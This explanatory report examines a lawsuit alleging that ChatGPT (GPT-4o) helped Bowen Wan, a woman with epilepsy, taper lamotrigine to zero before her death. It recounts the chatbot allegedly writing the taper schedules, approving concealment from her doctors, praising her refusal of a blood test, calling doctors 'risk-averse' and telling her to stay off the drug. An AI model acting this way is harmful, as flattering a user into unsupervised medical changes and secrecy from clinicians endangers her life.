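# What ChatGPT allegedly told Bowen Wan about stopping lamotrigine and hiding it from her doctors

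## Bowen Wan, her epilepsy and the sources for what ChatGPT said

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in Seattle in February 2026. On 27 October 2026 her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT wrote their daughter a roughly 25-day plan for stopping lamotrigine, the drug that held back her seizures, advised her to keep the plan from her doctors, and reassured her when symptoms appeared. No court has ruled on these allegations.

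The parents make these allegations in the complaint that opened their lawsuit. They say the replies came from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about a day after Wan's death.

### Wan's illness and her use of ChatGPT

Wan learned at 14 that she had epilepsy. In *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, Colliander (2026) describes her as an only child who worked on machine learning at Amazon in Seattle. She was a Chinese national, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

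Accounts of how ill Wan was seem to differ. Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, written for the technology site Futurism, that Wan's medication began to work less well around 2021 and that she then had seizures almost every day. She went on disability leave and spent most of her time at home, afraid of having a seizure in public. Colliander writes that lamotrigine, a daily drug that prevents epileptic seizures, had cut hers to a few a month. Both can be true if the improvement came after the period of almost daily seizures, which seems the most likely reading, though neither writer dates the improvement. The order matters because judging what stopping the drug did to her requires knowing how many seizures she was having while she took it.

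EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Wan's dose of lamotrigine was 400 milligrams a day. That is an ordinary amount for an adult. Colliander writes that her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos of UW Medicine in Seattle, told the New York Times that it would have been malpractice for him to take away a drug that was obviously working.

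Wan started using ChatGPT in 2023. Dupré, citing the Times, reports that by 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it in Chinese, on subjects from relationships to her medication, and that she told it she saw it "as a friend". In November 2025, Amazon told her it was eliminating her job. She had interviews coming up and worried that lamotrigine was impairing her speech.

The worry was worth raising with a doctor. Some people who take lamotrigine report trouble speaking, although neurologists generally consider it one of the epilepsy drugs less likely to impair thinking and language. Seizures, poor sleep and anxiety can also disturb speech. A specialist who heard the complaint could have looked for the cause, tried a somewhat lower dose or moved her gradually to another drug.

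### Seizures, lamotrigine and SUDEP

A seizure happens when large groups of nerve cells in the brain fire together, too fast and out of control. Epilepsy is the lasting tendency to have seizures. In a tonic-clonic seizure, the kind most people picture, a person loses consciousness, stiffens and then jerks for a minute or two. Many seizures look very different. A focal seizure begins in one area of the brain, and its signs depend on what that area does. The person may stare, stop answering, pluck at their clothes or speak nonsense, and remember none of it afterwards. Someone who is alone may realise they had a seizure only because they can't account for part of the afternoon. Confusion, exhaustion and difficulty finding words can follow for minutes or hours.

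This makes some seizures easy to explain away. Confusion and lost time have many harmless causes, but a doctor would treat them as possible seizures in a person with epilepsy who is cutting down her medication, until there was good reason to think otherwise. Neither EconoTimes nor Colliander names the type of seizure Wan usually had.

Lamotrigine, which American pharmacies sell as Lamictal and under other names, is thought to limit rapid firing by nerve cells. A nerve cell fires when sodium ions rush in through small channels in its outer membrane. After each firing, the channels lock briefly before they can open again. Lamotrigine binds to locked channels and keeps them locked longer. This has little effect on a cell firing at a normal pace, but a cell firing in the rapid bursts of a seizure runs short of channels that are ready to open. This is the leading explanation, but pharmacologists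 have not settled the whole mechanism.

Lamotrigine suppresses seizures but does not cure epilepsy, so it protects only while there is enough of it in the blood. An adult who takes no interacting medicines clears half of the drug in a little over a day, so after a dose cut the blood level takes about a week to settle at a lower level. A person who has been off lamotrigine for more than about a week normally has to restart at a small dose and increase it over several weeks, because a high starting dose raises the risk of a dangerous rash.

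A taper reduces a drug's dose in steps, here to zero. EconoTimes cites the 2025 US label for Lamictal, which carries a warning that people with epilepsy who stop abruptly may have more frequent seizures. The label's instructions are to reduce the dose by about half each week over at least two weeks, unless a safety concern requires a faster withdrawal. Those instructions are for people who already have a reason to stop. Poolos was talking about a separate question, whether someone who still has seizures every month should stop at all. The alleged plan ran longer than the label's minimum, so its length alone is not enough to support the parents' case. The more serious allegation is that the plan took a patient with active epilepsy to zero while none of her doctors knew.

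A blood test can measure a patient's lamotrigine level. Laboratories print a therapeutic range beside the result, which is the span of blood levels they list as usual for effective treatment. The range in the complaint is 3 to 14 micrograms per millilitre, according to EconoTimes. Some people stay free of seizures below the range and others need levels above it, so neurologists like to compare a new result with the same patient's earlier ones, taken when she was doing well. A level far below the range is still a clear sign that a patient prescribed a normal dose has missed pills, cut down or stopped.

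The King County medical examiner attributed Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Pathologists make this diagnosis when a person with epilepsy has died and they have ruled out injury, drowning and any other cause an autopsy can find. In many cases the person seems to have a tonic-clonic seizure, often during sleep, and in the minutes afterward their breathing fails, then their heartbeat. Usually nobody witnesses the death. SUDEP kills roughly one in a thousand adults with epilepsy each year. Frequent tonic-clonic seizures are the best-established risk factor, so stopping a drug that prevents them plausibly raises the risk. But SUDEP also kills people who take every dose, and the diagnosis alone cannot show why a particular person died when they did.

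### The chat logs and the people who have quoted them

Everything outsiders know about the conversations comes from the chat logs, which contain more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. Her parents' lawyers and the New York Times have gone through the logs and published extracts.

The complaint is the fullest statement of what the parents intend to prove. The parents' lawyers, Schenk Law Firm, filed it in San Francisco County Superior Court, posted it online and keep a page about the case. They chose quotations that help their clients, and nothing obliges them to include messages that would help OpenAI. But they have good reasons not to invent quotations. California's rules of procedure expose lawyers to sanctions if they sign factual allegations without evidence, and OpenAI is well placed to catch a forged ChatGPT reply. In the remarks that EconoTimes reports, OpenAI spokesman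 Drew Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and pointed out that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT, but he did not dispute the quotations.

Teddy Rosenbluth's article in the New York Times appeared on the day of the filing. It is a better guide than the complaint to the tone and course of the conversations, because the newspaper is not seeking damages, showed the exchanges to Poolos and other medical professionals, and obtained OpenAI's comment. However, the article is not fully independent of the family. The logs contain 270,000 messages, too many to read in a day, so the newspaper must have had them before the parents sued, most likely from the parents or their lawyers. Only a comparison with OpenAI's own records could show whether anyone removed anything from the logs first.

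Other journalists based their articles on these two sources. EconoTimes stays close to the complaint and usually marks an allegation as one. Dupré combines the complaint with the Times. Colliander draws on the law firm's page, the Times and a TechCrunch report from the day of the filing, and generally makes clear which of them a statement comes from. These articles are useful for cross-checking dates and doses, but they add little support for a quotation. If three of them carry the same sentence from ChatGPT and all took it from the Times, they count as one piece of evidence.

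Short summaries are the least reliable, mostly because they compress the claims. *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), from the Pittsburgh television station WPXI, reduces the lawsuit to an allegation of "fatal medical advice", which combines two claims that need separate proof: that ChatGPT gave the advice, and that the advice killed her. Law360's one-sentence summary of the suit calls lamotrigine the medication "that was keeping their daughter alive", which is the parents' case and not a medical finding. Better articles also contain small errors. Dupré opens by saying that Wan "died of a seizure", but the medical examiner's finding was SUDEP, which can be diagnosed without establishing that a seizure took place.

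Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, so the English quotations are presumably translations, and the replies that Colliander prints in Swedish have probably been translated twice. The gist of an instruction to skip a dose or to keep quiet at an appointment should survive translation, but shades of meaning may not. Chinese, like English, has several ways of telling someone not to worry, some of them little more than politeness, and a translator has to choose how firm to make the English. The original Chinese will matter wherever the dispute is about how strongly ChatGPT urged something.

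### What a selection from 270,000 messages can prove

If the complaint and the Times together quoted a hundred of the 270,000 messages, that would be less than one in 2,500. Reading the full set once, at ten seconds a message, would take 750 hours, or nearly nineteen working weeks, so anyone who uses the logs has to search and sample. The total is also a little unclear. At 1,500 messages a week, 270,000 would take 180 weeks, but Wan had been using ChatGPT for at most about 163. The weekly figure may count only the messages she sent, or her true average may have been well above 1,500.

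For some of the allegations, the selection of messages hardly matters. One authentic message would be enough to show that GPT-4o produced a schedule ending at zero milligrams, or that it told her to say nothing to her doctor. If ChatGPT also told her on twenty other days to call the clinic, a jury might think differently about OpenAI's responsibility, but those messages would not disprove the advice to conceal.

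Other allegations concern a pattern, and a handful of quotations supports those much less well. To show that ChatGPT regularly soothed Wan when it should have sent her for help, one would need to know how often she voiced a worry and how ChatGPT replied each time, including the unremarkable replies. The Times counted how often she expressed concern, which is better evidence than a few striking examples, but the count doesn't show how many of the replies were reassuring, how many urged caution and how many did both. Quotations picked by people searching a huge archive for harmful replies should be treated with suspicion, and so should those picked by OpenAI's lawyers, who can be expected to search for warnings.

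Context can also change how a single reply reads. A chatbot's answer depends on the earlier messages, any standing instructions from the user and whatever the product has stored from past chats. A quoted reply may follow a neutral question or an hour in which Wan pressed for the answer she wanted. Such pressure would bear on how the failure came about and whether OpenAI should have foreseen it, but it would not make the reply safe.

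Even a complete and honest reading of the logs would show only what Wan typed and what ChatGPT wrote back. Her report of a dose is good evidence of what she meant to take, and probably of what she took, but nobody watched her take it. ChatGPT also could not examine her, so the logs contain only her own account of her symptoms, which may be incomplete if some of them were seizures that blurred her memory.

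## May 2025 to January 2026: from splitting pills to a 25-day plan to stop lamotrigine

Eight months before she began to come off lamotrigine, Wan used ChatGPT to change how she took a different drug, an antidepressant. Far less was at stake, but both times she feared that a medicine was slowing her down, and ChatGPT allegedly helped her take less than her doctor had prescribed without his knowledge.

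### The antidepressant tablets

Two Chinese articles give the most detail about the earlier episode. *ChatGPT被指教唆癫痫患者减药致其去世，OpenAI遭起诉* (2026), from the technology news site IT之家, cites both the Times and the complaint and dates the episode to May 2025. Wan had a new antidepressant and asked ChatGPT whether it would affect her ability to write code. *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), from the news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng), follows the Times closely, so its account of the chat logs is secondhand. It adds that Wan hoped to return to software development after her sick leave. She had ChatGPT compare drugs and doses and draft a message asking her doctor for a different prescription.

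The doctor was Nicholas Poolos, her epilepsy specialist. Depression is common in people with epilepsy and some antidepressants make seizures more likely, so it is unsurprising that he handled this prescription too. Wan asked him for a very low starting dose. Poolos agreed to change the drug but thought the dose she wanted was too small to work. She passed his answer to ChatGPT. According to IT之家, ChatGPT advised her to accept 5-milligram tablets while privately intending to take less, and coached her to cut each one into quarters. A quarter would be 1.25 milligrams.

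The two articles differ on who suggested splitting the tablets. IT之家 reports that ChatGPT told Wan to do it. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT first suggested she let Poolos prescribe what he thought right and then decide for herself how low to start. Wan then asked whether she could split the tablets without telling him, and ChatGPT said yes. 凤凰网's longer version is probably closer to the logs, since IT之家 condenses the exchange into a few sentences. If so, Wan was the first to suggest hiding the change, after ChatGPT had suggested departing from the prescription.

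ChatGPT called the practice "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and, 凤凰网 reports, said that some doctors tacitly accept it. Medical professionals told the Times that they had never heard of the term and would not advise patients to do this. Their objection to the practice matters more than their unfamiliarity with the term, because they were presumably responding to a translation, which may account for some of the phrase's strangeness.

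ChatGPT's phrase made secretly taking less than the prescribed dose sound like something a doctor had approved. Doctors do let some patients adjust their own doses, which is usually called self-titration. People with diabetes, for example, often raise or lower their insulin within limits agreed with a clinic, and this works because the clinic knows about it. Deliberately taking less than prescribed without telling the doctor is usually called intentional non-adherence, and doctors try to find out about it so that they can discuss the reason.

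A quarter of a small antidepressant tablet is unlikely to have hurt Wan directly, but Poolos would have been judging the drug by a dose she was not taking. If it had failed to help, he might have raised the dose or given up on a medicine she had never properly tried. Neither article reports how long she kept splitting tablets or whether it harmed her.

The quartered tablets were not part of the lamotrigine taper, though both involved the same doctor and the same secrecy. IT之家 and 凤凰网 both call the drug an antidepressant and place the episode before Wan raised the idea of cutting lamotrigine. The tablet size alone doesn't rule out lamotrigine, which also comes in 5-milligram tablets, mainly for children. The pill-splitting shows how ChatGPT had treated her doctor's advice in the past, but it isn't evidence of how much lamotrigine she took in 2026.

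### The layoff and the interviews

On her 31st birthday, in November 2025, Wan learned that Amazon was laying her off. 凤凰网 reports that she was still on sick leave and was waiting for the company's lawyers to supply documents for her green card. IT之家 writes that her job and her permission to work would both end in mid-February 2026. According to 凤凰网, she needed a new job by then to stay in the United States.

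Neither article specifies her visa type. If she held an H-1B, a common visa for foreign engineers at American technology companies, she would normally have had up to 60 days after her last day of employment to find another employer. Her real deadline may therefore have been later than mid-February.

Her epilepsy was better than it had been for years. 凤凰网 reports that she used to have several seizures on some days, even after trying other drugs, and that her doctors had discussed whether brain surgery might suit her. Then, over roughly the year before the layoff, they gradually raised the dose of a new drug and her seizures fell to a few a month. This makes clear that the almost daily seizures came before the improvement, an order that Dupré and Colliander left unclear.

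凤凰网 does not name the new drug in that passage, but IT之家 attributes the improvement to 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day. WPXI reports that Wan had taken lamotrigine for several years, which doesn't quite fit the word "new". Perhaps she had taken a smaller dose for some time before her doctors raised it. Either way, by January 2026 she was taking a drug that helped after others had failed, though she still had seizures.

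The interviews would include technical tests and conversation in English, her second language. WPXI reports that she was already having trouble with her memory and speech. Lamotrigine was a plausible cause, since side effects of this kind are more likely at higher doses. Her remaining seizures were also a plausible cause, and cutting the drug would probably make those worse.

### What Wan asked for and what ChatGPT supplied

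In January Wan told ChatGPT that she wanted to take less lamotrigine so that she would speak better in interviews. IT之家, 凤凰网 and WPXI agree that she raised the subject and that ChatGPT wrote the schedule. Law360 reports that her parents allege ChatGPT "designed" it. Another, shorter 凤凰网 article, *31岁华人女工程师停药后死亡，家属指控ChatGPT指导减药并起诉OpenAI* (2026), draws on the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review and the family's lawyers and describes a day-by-day plan that no doctor had prescribed. According to the complaint, as reported by EconoTimes, the plan started on 16 January and reached a dose of zero about 25 days later.

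According to these articles, Wan asked to take less lamotrigine, but the plan ended with her taking none. The articles don't report who first mentioned stopping completely.

If lamotrigine was affecting her speech, a modest reduction might have been enough, and a careful adviser would have considered that before anything more drastic. If Wan insisted on stopping altogether, ChatGPT went along with a dangerous request. If she asked only for a lower dose and ChatGPT proposed stopping altogether, it turned a request that a doctor might have granted into one that Poolos would have refused. OpenAI would then find it much harder to present the plan as her own decision. The messages from the days around 16 January should show which she asked for, and someone could read those without reading the other quarter of a million.

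The Times, according to 凤凰网, found in the logs that ChatGPT accompanied each new timetable with predictions of how her language would improve. Her parents make a similar allegation in the complaint. ChatGPT had no good basis for such predictions, because nobody had established that lamotrigine was causing the problem and people differ widely in how they respond to a change of dose.

The timing was poor even if the drug was to blame. The plan began on 16 January, and the dose would have reached zero around 10 February, only days before the mid-February deadline. Any interview that could lead to a job by then would fall during the taper, when her risk of seizures was rising and some of the drug was still in her blood. The plan was meant to help her in those interviews, but it put them at risk, because a seizure can leave a person struggling for words for hours.

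凤凰网 reports that the discussion ran for hours and that ChatGPT's early replies included advice to consult a doctor. As Wan kept asking, ChatGPT replaced that advice with praise for managing her own medication.

OpenAI could argue from this that she received proper advice and ignored it. But a suggestion to see a doctor loses most of its effect when it is followed by a complete schedule for doing without one. A pharmacist who told a customer to ask her doctor and then wrote out the doses anyway would still be open to criticism. The early replies may even help the parents, because they show that GPT-4o could give better advice in the same conversation.

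"Consult your doctor" is also a weak warning because it leaves out that stopping lamotrigine can bring back frequent seizures, which can kill. Neither IT之家 nor 凤凰网 mentions a warning that specific in the January planning. The logs may still contain one, and OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to look for it.

### One withdrawal, several schedules

EconoTimes, following the complaint, describes a single plan. Colliander, crediting TechCrunch, writes of "schedules." 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT kept producing new timetables as Wan kept asking, which explains both descriptions. ChatGPT seems to have written several schedules for one withdrawal. The "about 25 days" may be the length of one schedule or the lawyers' measure of the whole period.

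WPXI, relaying the Seattle television station KIRO, reports an allegation that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions. Colliander quotes a press statement in which the parents' lawyer, Benjamin Schenk, says that ChatGPT wrote the taper dose by dose and adjusted it when Wan had seizures. Schenk does not say in which direction. (He also treats her episodes as seizures, which is the parents' reading of what she described.)

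Whether ChatGPT sped up or slowed down the taper in response to seizures could be one of the more important facts in the case. A doctor who learned that a patient was having more seizures during a taper would usually stop reducing the dose, and might well return to the last dose that had prevented them. If ChatGPT responded to seizures by reducing the dose faster, it did the opposite of what it should have done. If it slowed the taper, OpenAI could point to at least one sensible response. WPXI does not connect the faster reductions with seizures, so it would be wrong to combine the two reports into one allegation.

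IT之家 reports that three days into the taper, around 19 January, Wan asked whether a recorded dose of 150 milligrams would look better than 200 at her green card medical examination. The parents allege that ChatGPT agreed. IT之家 adds that ChatGPT then changed the lowest dose in the plan to 150 milligrams. If this is accurate, ChatGPT based the new dose on how it would look to an immigration official rather than on how Wan felt.

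### The conflicting dose figures

Reports disagree partly because articles use the same number for different things, and partly because some of the wording is loose. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of Rosenbluth's New York Times article, opens with an AI-generated summary that says ChatGPT helped Wan cut lamotrigine "from 400mg towards 0mg". The phrase doesn't make clear whether she reached 0mg.

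| Figure | What it describes | Who reports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg, cut into quarters | Antidepressant tablets in 2025 | IT之家 | The Times and the complaint |
| 400 mg a day | Lamotrigine dose before the taper | EconoTimes, 凤凰网 | The complaint; the Times |
| 0 mg | Where the plan was to end | EconoTimes, 凤凰网 | The complaint; the Times |
| 0 mg | What Wan was taking near the end | 凤凰网 | The Times's reading of the logs |
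| "towards 0mg" | How far the dose fell | The Straits Times | AI-generated summary |
| 150 mg or 200 mg | Numbers to show an immigration examiner | IT之家 | The complaint |
| 150 mg | Lowest dose in a revised plan | IT之家 | Probably the complaint |

IT之家 presents "150 mg" and "200 mg" as alternatives for the examination, and they are unlikely to be the doses Wan had reached "three days into the taper." If the plan had gone from 400 milligrams to zero in equal steps over 25 days, she would still have been taking well over 300 milligrams on the third day. To be at either dose by then, she would have had to cut her original dose by at least half almost at once.

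It is less clear where the numbers came from. Both are standard lamotrigine tablet strengths, and many people who take 400 milligrams a day take one 200-milligram tablet in the morning and another in the evening, so the 200 may have been the figure on her pill bottle. The question is also confused as IT之家 reports it. Wan asked about "blood or medication records" showing a number of milligrams, but a laboratory reports the concentration of a drug in the blood, not the size of the dose. The confusion could be hers, or it could have come from translation or summary.

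The revised minimum of 150 milligrams is harder to explain, because a plan with that minimum no longer ends at zero. IT之家 writes that ChatGPT "finally" set this figure, which probably means that it was the last figure in that conversation rather than in the whole plan, because 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT later told Wan to stay at zero. The 150 milligrams may have been meant to last only until the examination. Neither article reports when or why the plan went back to zero, and the messages from late January would be needed to establish whether Wan ever stayed at 150.

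### Whether she reached zero

EconoTimes is inconsistent about whether Wan reduced her dose to zero. The line beneath its headline reports that she did, according to the complaint, but the article itself reports only that the plan called for it, which does not show that she followed the plan to the end.

Wan likely stopped taking lamotrigine completely, though how long she had been at zero is much less certain. The best evidence is an exchange that 凤凰网 takes from the Times. In it, Wan had stopped taking the drug and asked whether she should start again and go more slowly. ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. Her question makes sense only if she had already told ChatGPT that she was taking nothing. The blood test after her death is consistent with that, because it found far less lamotrigine than the usual range.

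Going by the dates in the complaint, if the 25-day plan began on 16 January, it would have ended on 9 or 10 February, depending on whether the first day is counted. Wan sent her last message on 11 February, so on the original timetable she would have been without lamotrigine for roughly a day or two. If ChatGPT sped up the cuts, as her parents allege, it would have been longer. Lamotrigine clears quickly enough that a few days make a big difference to how much was left in her body.

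They also affect what a doctor could have done when she asked about starting again. Someone who stopped only a day or two ago usually doesn't need the slow restart that guards against a rash. If the original dates are right, Wan asked when a doctor could probably have restored much of her protection quickly, and ChatGPT advised her to wait.

### What was wrong with the plan

The plan ran 11 days longer than the two-week minimum on the Lamictal label, as OpenAI's lawyers may well point out, but doctors who are in no hurry often take months. The total length is also little guide to how steep the individual cuts were. Neither EconoTimes nor 凤凰网 prints the steps, and it would be a bad idea to publish them in a form that someone could copy. Halving the dose each week, as the label advises, makes each cut smaller than the one before, whereas equal cuts remove a growing share of the remaining dose.

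Another weakness of cutting the dose every day or two is that the blood level, which takes about a week to settle, never catches up. A patient who feels fine one morning is still partly protected by the previous week's larger doses, so she may conclude that the lower dose suits her before she has felt its full effect. Doctors usually hold each dose for a week or more, which gives problems time to appear before the next cut.

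Deciding to stop lamotrigine was a more basic mistake than stopping it too quickly. Neurologists usually consider taking a patient off seizure medication only after a long period without seizures, commonly two years or more, and even then many patients relapse. Wan was having several seizures a month. Other drugs had already failed, which made the case for stopping even weaker. Once two or more suitable drugs have failed, the next one is unlikely to stop the seizures completely, so there is a strong reason to keep a drug that helps. According to both Chinese articles, Poolos told the Times that he would not have considered taking her off lamotrigine given her history.

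Doctors sometimes withdraw a drug that works, for instance because its side effects are intolerable. They normally build up a second drug before lowering the first, so that the patient is never without protection. None of the reports of ChatGPT's plan mentions a replacement drug.

Nobody was supervising the taper, either. A doctor would agree with the patient beforehand on when to stop the taper, such as after a longer seizure or more seizures than usual. The doctor might also prescribe an emergency medicine and ask a relative or friend to watch the patient, particularly at night. ChatGPT could do little of this because it had only Wan's own reports.

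One could reasonably argue, however, that ChatGPT's schedule might have made a bad decision somewhat safer. A competent adult is free to stop taking a drug, even against medical advice. A doctor whose patient was determined to stop might help her do it gradually, because the alternative was stopping overnight.

I don't think the argument fits the events as the Times and the complaint reportedly describe them. Wan does not seem to have made up her mind before she talked to ChatGPT. She asked about taking less, and ChatGPT encouraged her by predicting that her speech would improve. The argument is weakest for the last days, when she asked about going back on the drug and slowing down. Anyone trying to limit the harm would have welcomed that question and sent her to a doctor the same day.

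## January 2026: the advice not to tell her doctors

On 29 January, two weeks into the taper and about two weeks before she died, Wan saw her primary-care doctor, who could have ordered tests and called her epilepsy specialist the same day. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had advised her before the appointment not to mention that she was coming off lamotrigine.

### The appointment on 29 January

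The sources differ on how much of the idea was Wan's. EconoTimes, summarising the complaint, writes that ChatGPT advised her "not to disclose the taper", and Colliander describes the allegation similarly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* says the chatbot advised her to hide changes from "doctors" in general. 凤凰网, following the Times, instead reports that Wan concealed the plan from her primary-care doctor and that ChatGPT expressed approval.

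The complaint and the Times may be describing the same exchange differently. When Wan asked in 2025 about splitting her antidepressant tablets "without telling the doctor", ChatGPT replied "yes, you can absolutely do that", in the English version Dupré quotes. The secrecy was Wan's idea, but she was asking for advice and ChatGPT approved the plan, so a lawyer could fairly write that ChatGPT advised her to conceal the change. If the January exchange went the same way, the two accounts don't contradict each other. If ChatGPT brought up secrecy first, the parents have a stronger case than the Times's version suggests. None of these articles quotes the January message, so it isn't clear which happened.

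ChatGPT agreed in 2025 and added that the practice was especially common among "patients like you, who are highly cognitively sensitive". That gave Wan a flattering reason to think that ordinary medical advice didn't quite apply to her.

Neither EconoTimes nor Colliander reports what Wan and the doctor said to each other on 29 January. Clinics commonly go through a patient's list of medicines at each visit. If this one did, Wan either gave a false answer about lamotrigine or left the old dose on the list uncorrected. The clinic's notes may show which. Because they are separate from the chat logs, they could also be used to check what Wan told ChatGPT about the visit.

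### The blood test she declined

The doctor wanted a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level. EconoTimes and Colliander both report that, according to the complaint, Wan declined the test and ChatGPT praised her for it. Neither explains why the doctor wanted the test. It may have been routine for a patient on a seizure drug, or something about Wan may have worried the doctor.

Both articles report that ChatGPT praised Wan after she refused the test, and neither reports that it told her beforehand to refuse. On this evidence, the refusal was her own decision. It followed naturally from the earlier advice, though, because a patient hiding a taper has a reason to avoid a test that could reveal it.

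Praise that came after the refusal can't have caused it, but could still do harm. When Wan told ChatGPT what she had done, the clinic could probably still have drawn her blood the next day. A reply explaining what the test was for might have persuaded her to go back.

But the test alone might not have exposed the taper. If the cuts had been roughly even, Wan would have been taking about half of her earlier 400 milligrams a day by 29 January. If her level on the full dose had been 8 micrograms per millilitre, which is unremarkable, it would have fallen by slightly less than half, to somewhat above 4, because the blood level lags behind the dose. The laboratory range in the complaint starts at 3, so the report would have shown a normal result. A doctor would have needed one of her earlier results to see the fall. Steeper early cuts would have been easier to spot. Telling the doctor would have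 been more reliable, and also faster, because laboratories tend to take a few days to report a lamotrigine level and the result would probably have arrived in early February.

### The green-card medical exam

Wan may have had another reason to avoid a blood test. Around 19 January she had asked ChatGPT whether a dose of 150 milligrams would look better than 200 at her green-card medical exam, and it allegedly agreed that it would. According to IT之家, Wan supplied both numbers and the assumption that a lower dose would help her.

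The assumption was almost certainly wrong. The examiner is a doctor, known as a civil surgeon, whom US Citizenship and Immigration Services has authorised to do these exams. Civil surgeons follow technical instructions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Under US immigration law, an applicant can fail on medical grounds for a small number of reasons:

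- certain communicable diseases, such as infectious tuberculosis
- missing vaccinations
- a physical or mental disorder linked to behaviour that threatens people or property
- drug abuse or addiction

Neither epilepsy nor taking prescribed medicine for it is on the list. The drug abuse rule concerns controlled substances, and lamotrigine isn't one. The routine blood tests for an applicant of Wan's age screen for tuberculosis and syphilis, not seizure drugs.

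Her epilepsy could still have come up. A civil surgeon can record a serious or permanent illness as a "Class B" condition, which does not by itself bar anyone from a green card. Immigration officers also consider health, along with age, money, education and skills, when they judge whether an applicant is likely to depend on public support. An officer reviewing Wan's epilepsy closely would have had more reason to care about how often she had seizures and whether she could work than about her dose. A dose that controlled her seizures better would have helped with both.

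Reporting a misleading dose would have been riskier than reporting the true one. Wan's prescription was for 400 milligrams, so a record showing 150 or 200 could have prompted questions if the civil surgeon had asked for her specialist's records. Applicants also certify under penalty of perjury that the information they give for the medical form is true. If Wan had actually been taking 150 milligrams, reporting that dose would have been honest, but she would have weakened her treatment for no benefit.

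Wan may have refused the lamotrigine test on 29 January partly because it would have added a new blood result to her medical file, and on 19 January she had been worrying about what her records would show. None of the reports makes this connection, and her wish to hide the taper is enough to explain the refusal. But if she was thinking about the exam, a correct answer on 19 January would have removed one of her reasons for avoiding the test.

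### "Risk aversion"

Wan told ChatGPT in January that she distrusted her doctors. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT replied that doctors' advice often comes from "avoiding risk" and does not necessarily take full account of what would suit her best. This reply gave her a justification for the distrust she had already expressed. The wording is an English translation of 凤凰网's paraphrase, so the exact phrasing deserves little weight.

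This is partly true of medicine in general. Doctors sometimes order tests or avoid treatments because they fear being sued, and patients are sometimes right to push back. But it was a poor reason for Wan to ignore her doctors, because the main risk they wanted to avoid was that she would have more seizures. Someone who believes that doctors warn people mainly to protect themselves will also discount a serious warning as readily as a trivial one.

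According to 凤凰网, the parents also allege in the complaint that ChatGPT portrayed doctors as obstacles to be managed. The exchanges quoted so far fit that description fairly well. In 2025, for example, ChatGPT suggested letting Poolos prescribe what he liked and deciding the real dose afterwards. But 凤凰网 also reports that ChatGPT sometimes told Wan to consult a medical professional or to trust her doctor, so the parents' description doesn't fit all of the logs, even if it is right about the taper.

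### What Poolos said

Nicholas Poolos, whom 凤凰网 describes as one of the heads of UW Medicine's regional epilepsy centre in Seattle, ruled out taking Wan off lamotrigine and told the Times that doing so would have been malpractice. He said this after his patient's death, when any doctor would want to make clear that stopping the drug was not his decision, but most epilepsy specialists would probably agree with him.

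His answer was about stopping the drug. Neither 凤凰网 nor Colliander reports what he would have done about Wan's speech, or whether she ever told him it was troubling her. He was willing to change her antidepressant when she asked, which suggests he would not have dismissed her complaint. If she expected him to refuse to stop lamotrigine, she was right, but she could have asked him for help with her speech instead.

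### Respecting her choice without helping her hide it

Wan was entitled to stop taking lamotrigine and to refuse a blood test, and patients have no general legal duty to tell their doctors everything. ChatGPT could have explained the danger and still told her that the decision was hers.

ChatGPT could also have helped Wan prepare for the appointment. Many people find it hard to admit to a doctor that they have changed a treatment on their own, and a chatbot is well suited to helping them find the words. ChatGPT had already drafted messages to her doctor in 2025. Before 29 January, it could have written a short note for her to hand over without having to say much. The note could have listed each dose she had taken since the 16th, anything odd she had noticed, her interview dates and her question about speech.

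The advice to say nothing left her doctor making decisions on false information. A doctor who believed that Wan was taking 400 milligrams a day might have blamed a spell of confusion on poor sleep, or prescribed a medicine that makes seizures more likely, such as the antidepressant bupropion or the painkiller tramadol, with less caution than her real dose called for. Silence also left Wan less able to choose for herself, because she was deciding whether to continue without hearing from anyone who had examined her.

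ChatGPT could have accepted her reluctance and kept talking to her while still telling her that the doctor needed to know. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot that kept insisting on disclosure might have driven her away, perhaps to a worse source of advice. That is a fair concern about tone and persistence, but it doesn't justify recommending silence.

### What her doctors could have done

According to the dates in the complaint, Wan was still taking some lamotrigine on 29 January, so a doctor who knew about the taper could have stopped the taper then. After a call to Poolos's clinic, Wan might have returned to her old dose fairly quickly, without a slow restart.

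If Wan had still wanted a lower dose, Poolos could have tried one modest cut and held it for several weeks while she kept a diary of her seizures and speech. Blood tests before and after the cut would have shown how far her lamotrigine level had dropped.

Her speech problems needed a separate investigation. If they were worst in the hours after each dose, peaks in the drug's blood level might have caused them, and an extended-release tablet, which releases the drug slowly, could have lowered those peaks. If they came in sudden episodes, an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, might have shown whether small seizures were interrupting her speech.

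Wan could also have switched to a different drug, but the alternatives had drawbacks. Topiramate, another common seizure drug, is notorious for making it hard to find words. Levetiracetam can cause irritability and low mood, a concern for someone already prescribed an antidepressant. Building up the dose of a new drug first also takes weeks, so Wan could hardly have finished the switch by mid-February.

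A letter from her doctor might have helped her sooner. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, job applicants can ask employers for reasonable adjustments to an interview, such as extra time or written questions. Wan might not have wanted to tell an employer about her epilepsy, and an employer could have argued over the details. But a request would have addressed her problem, getting through the interviews, without changing her treatment.

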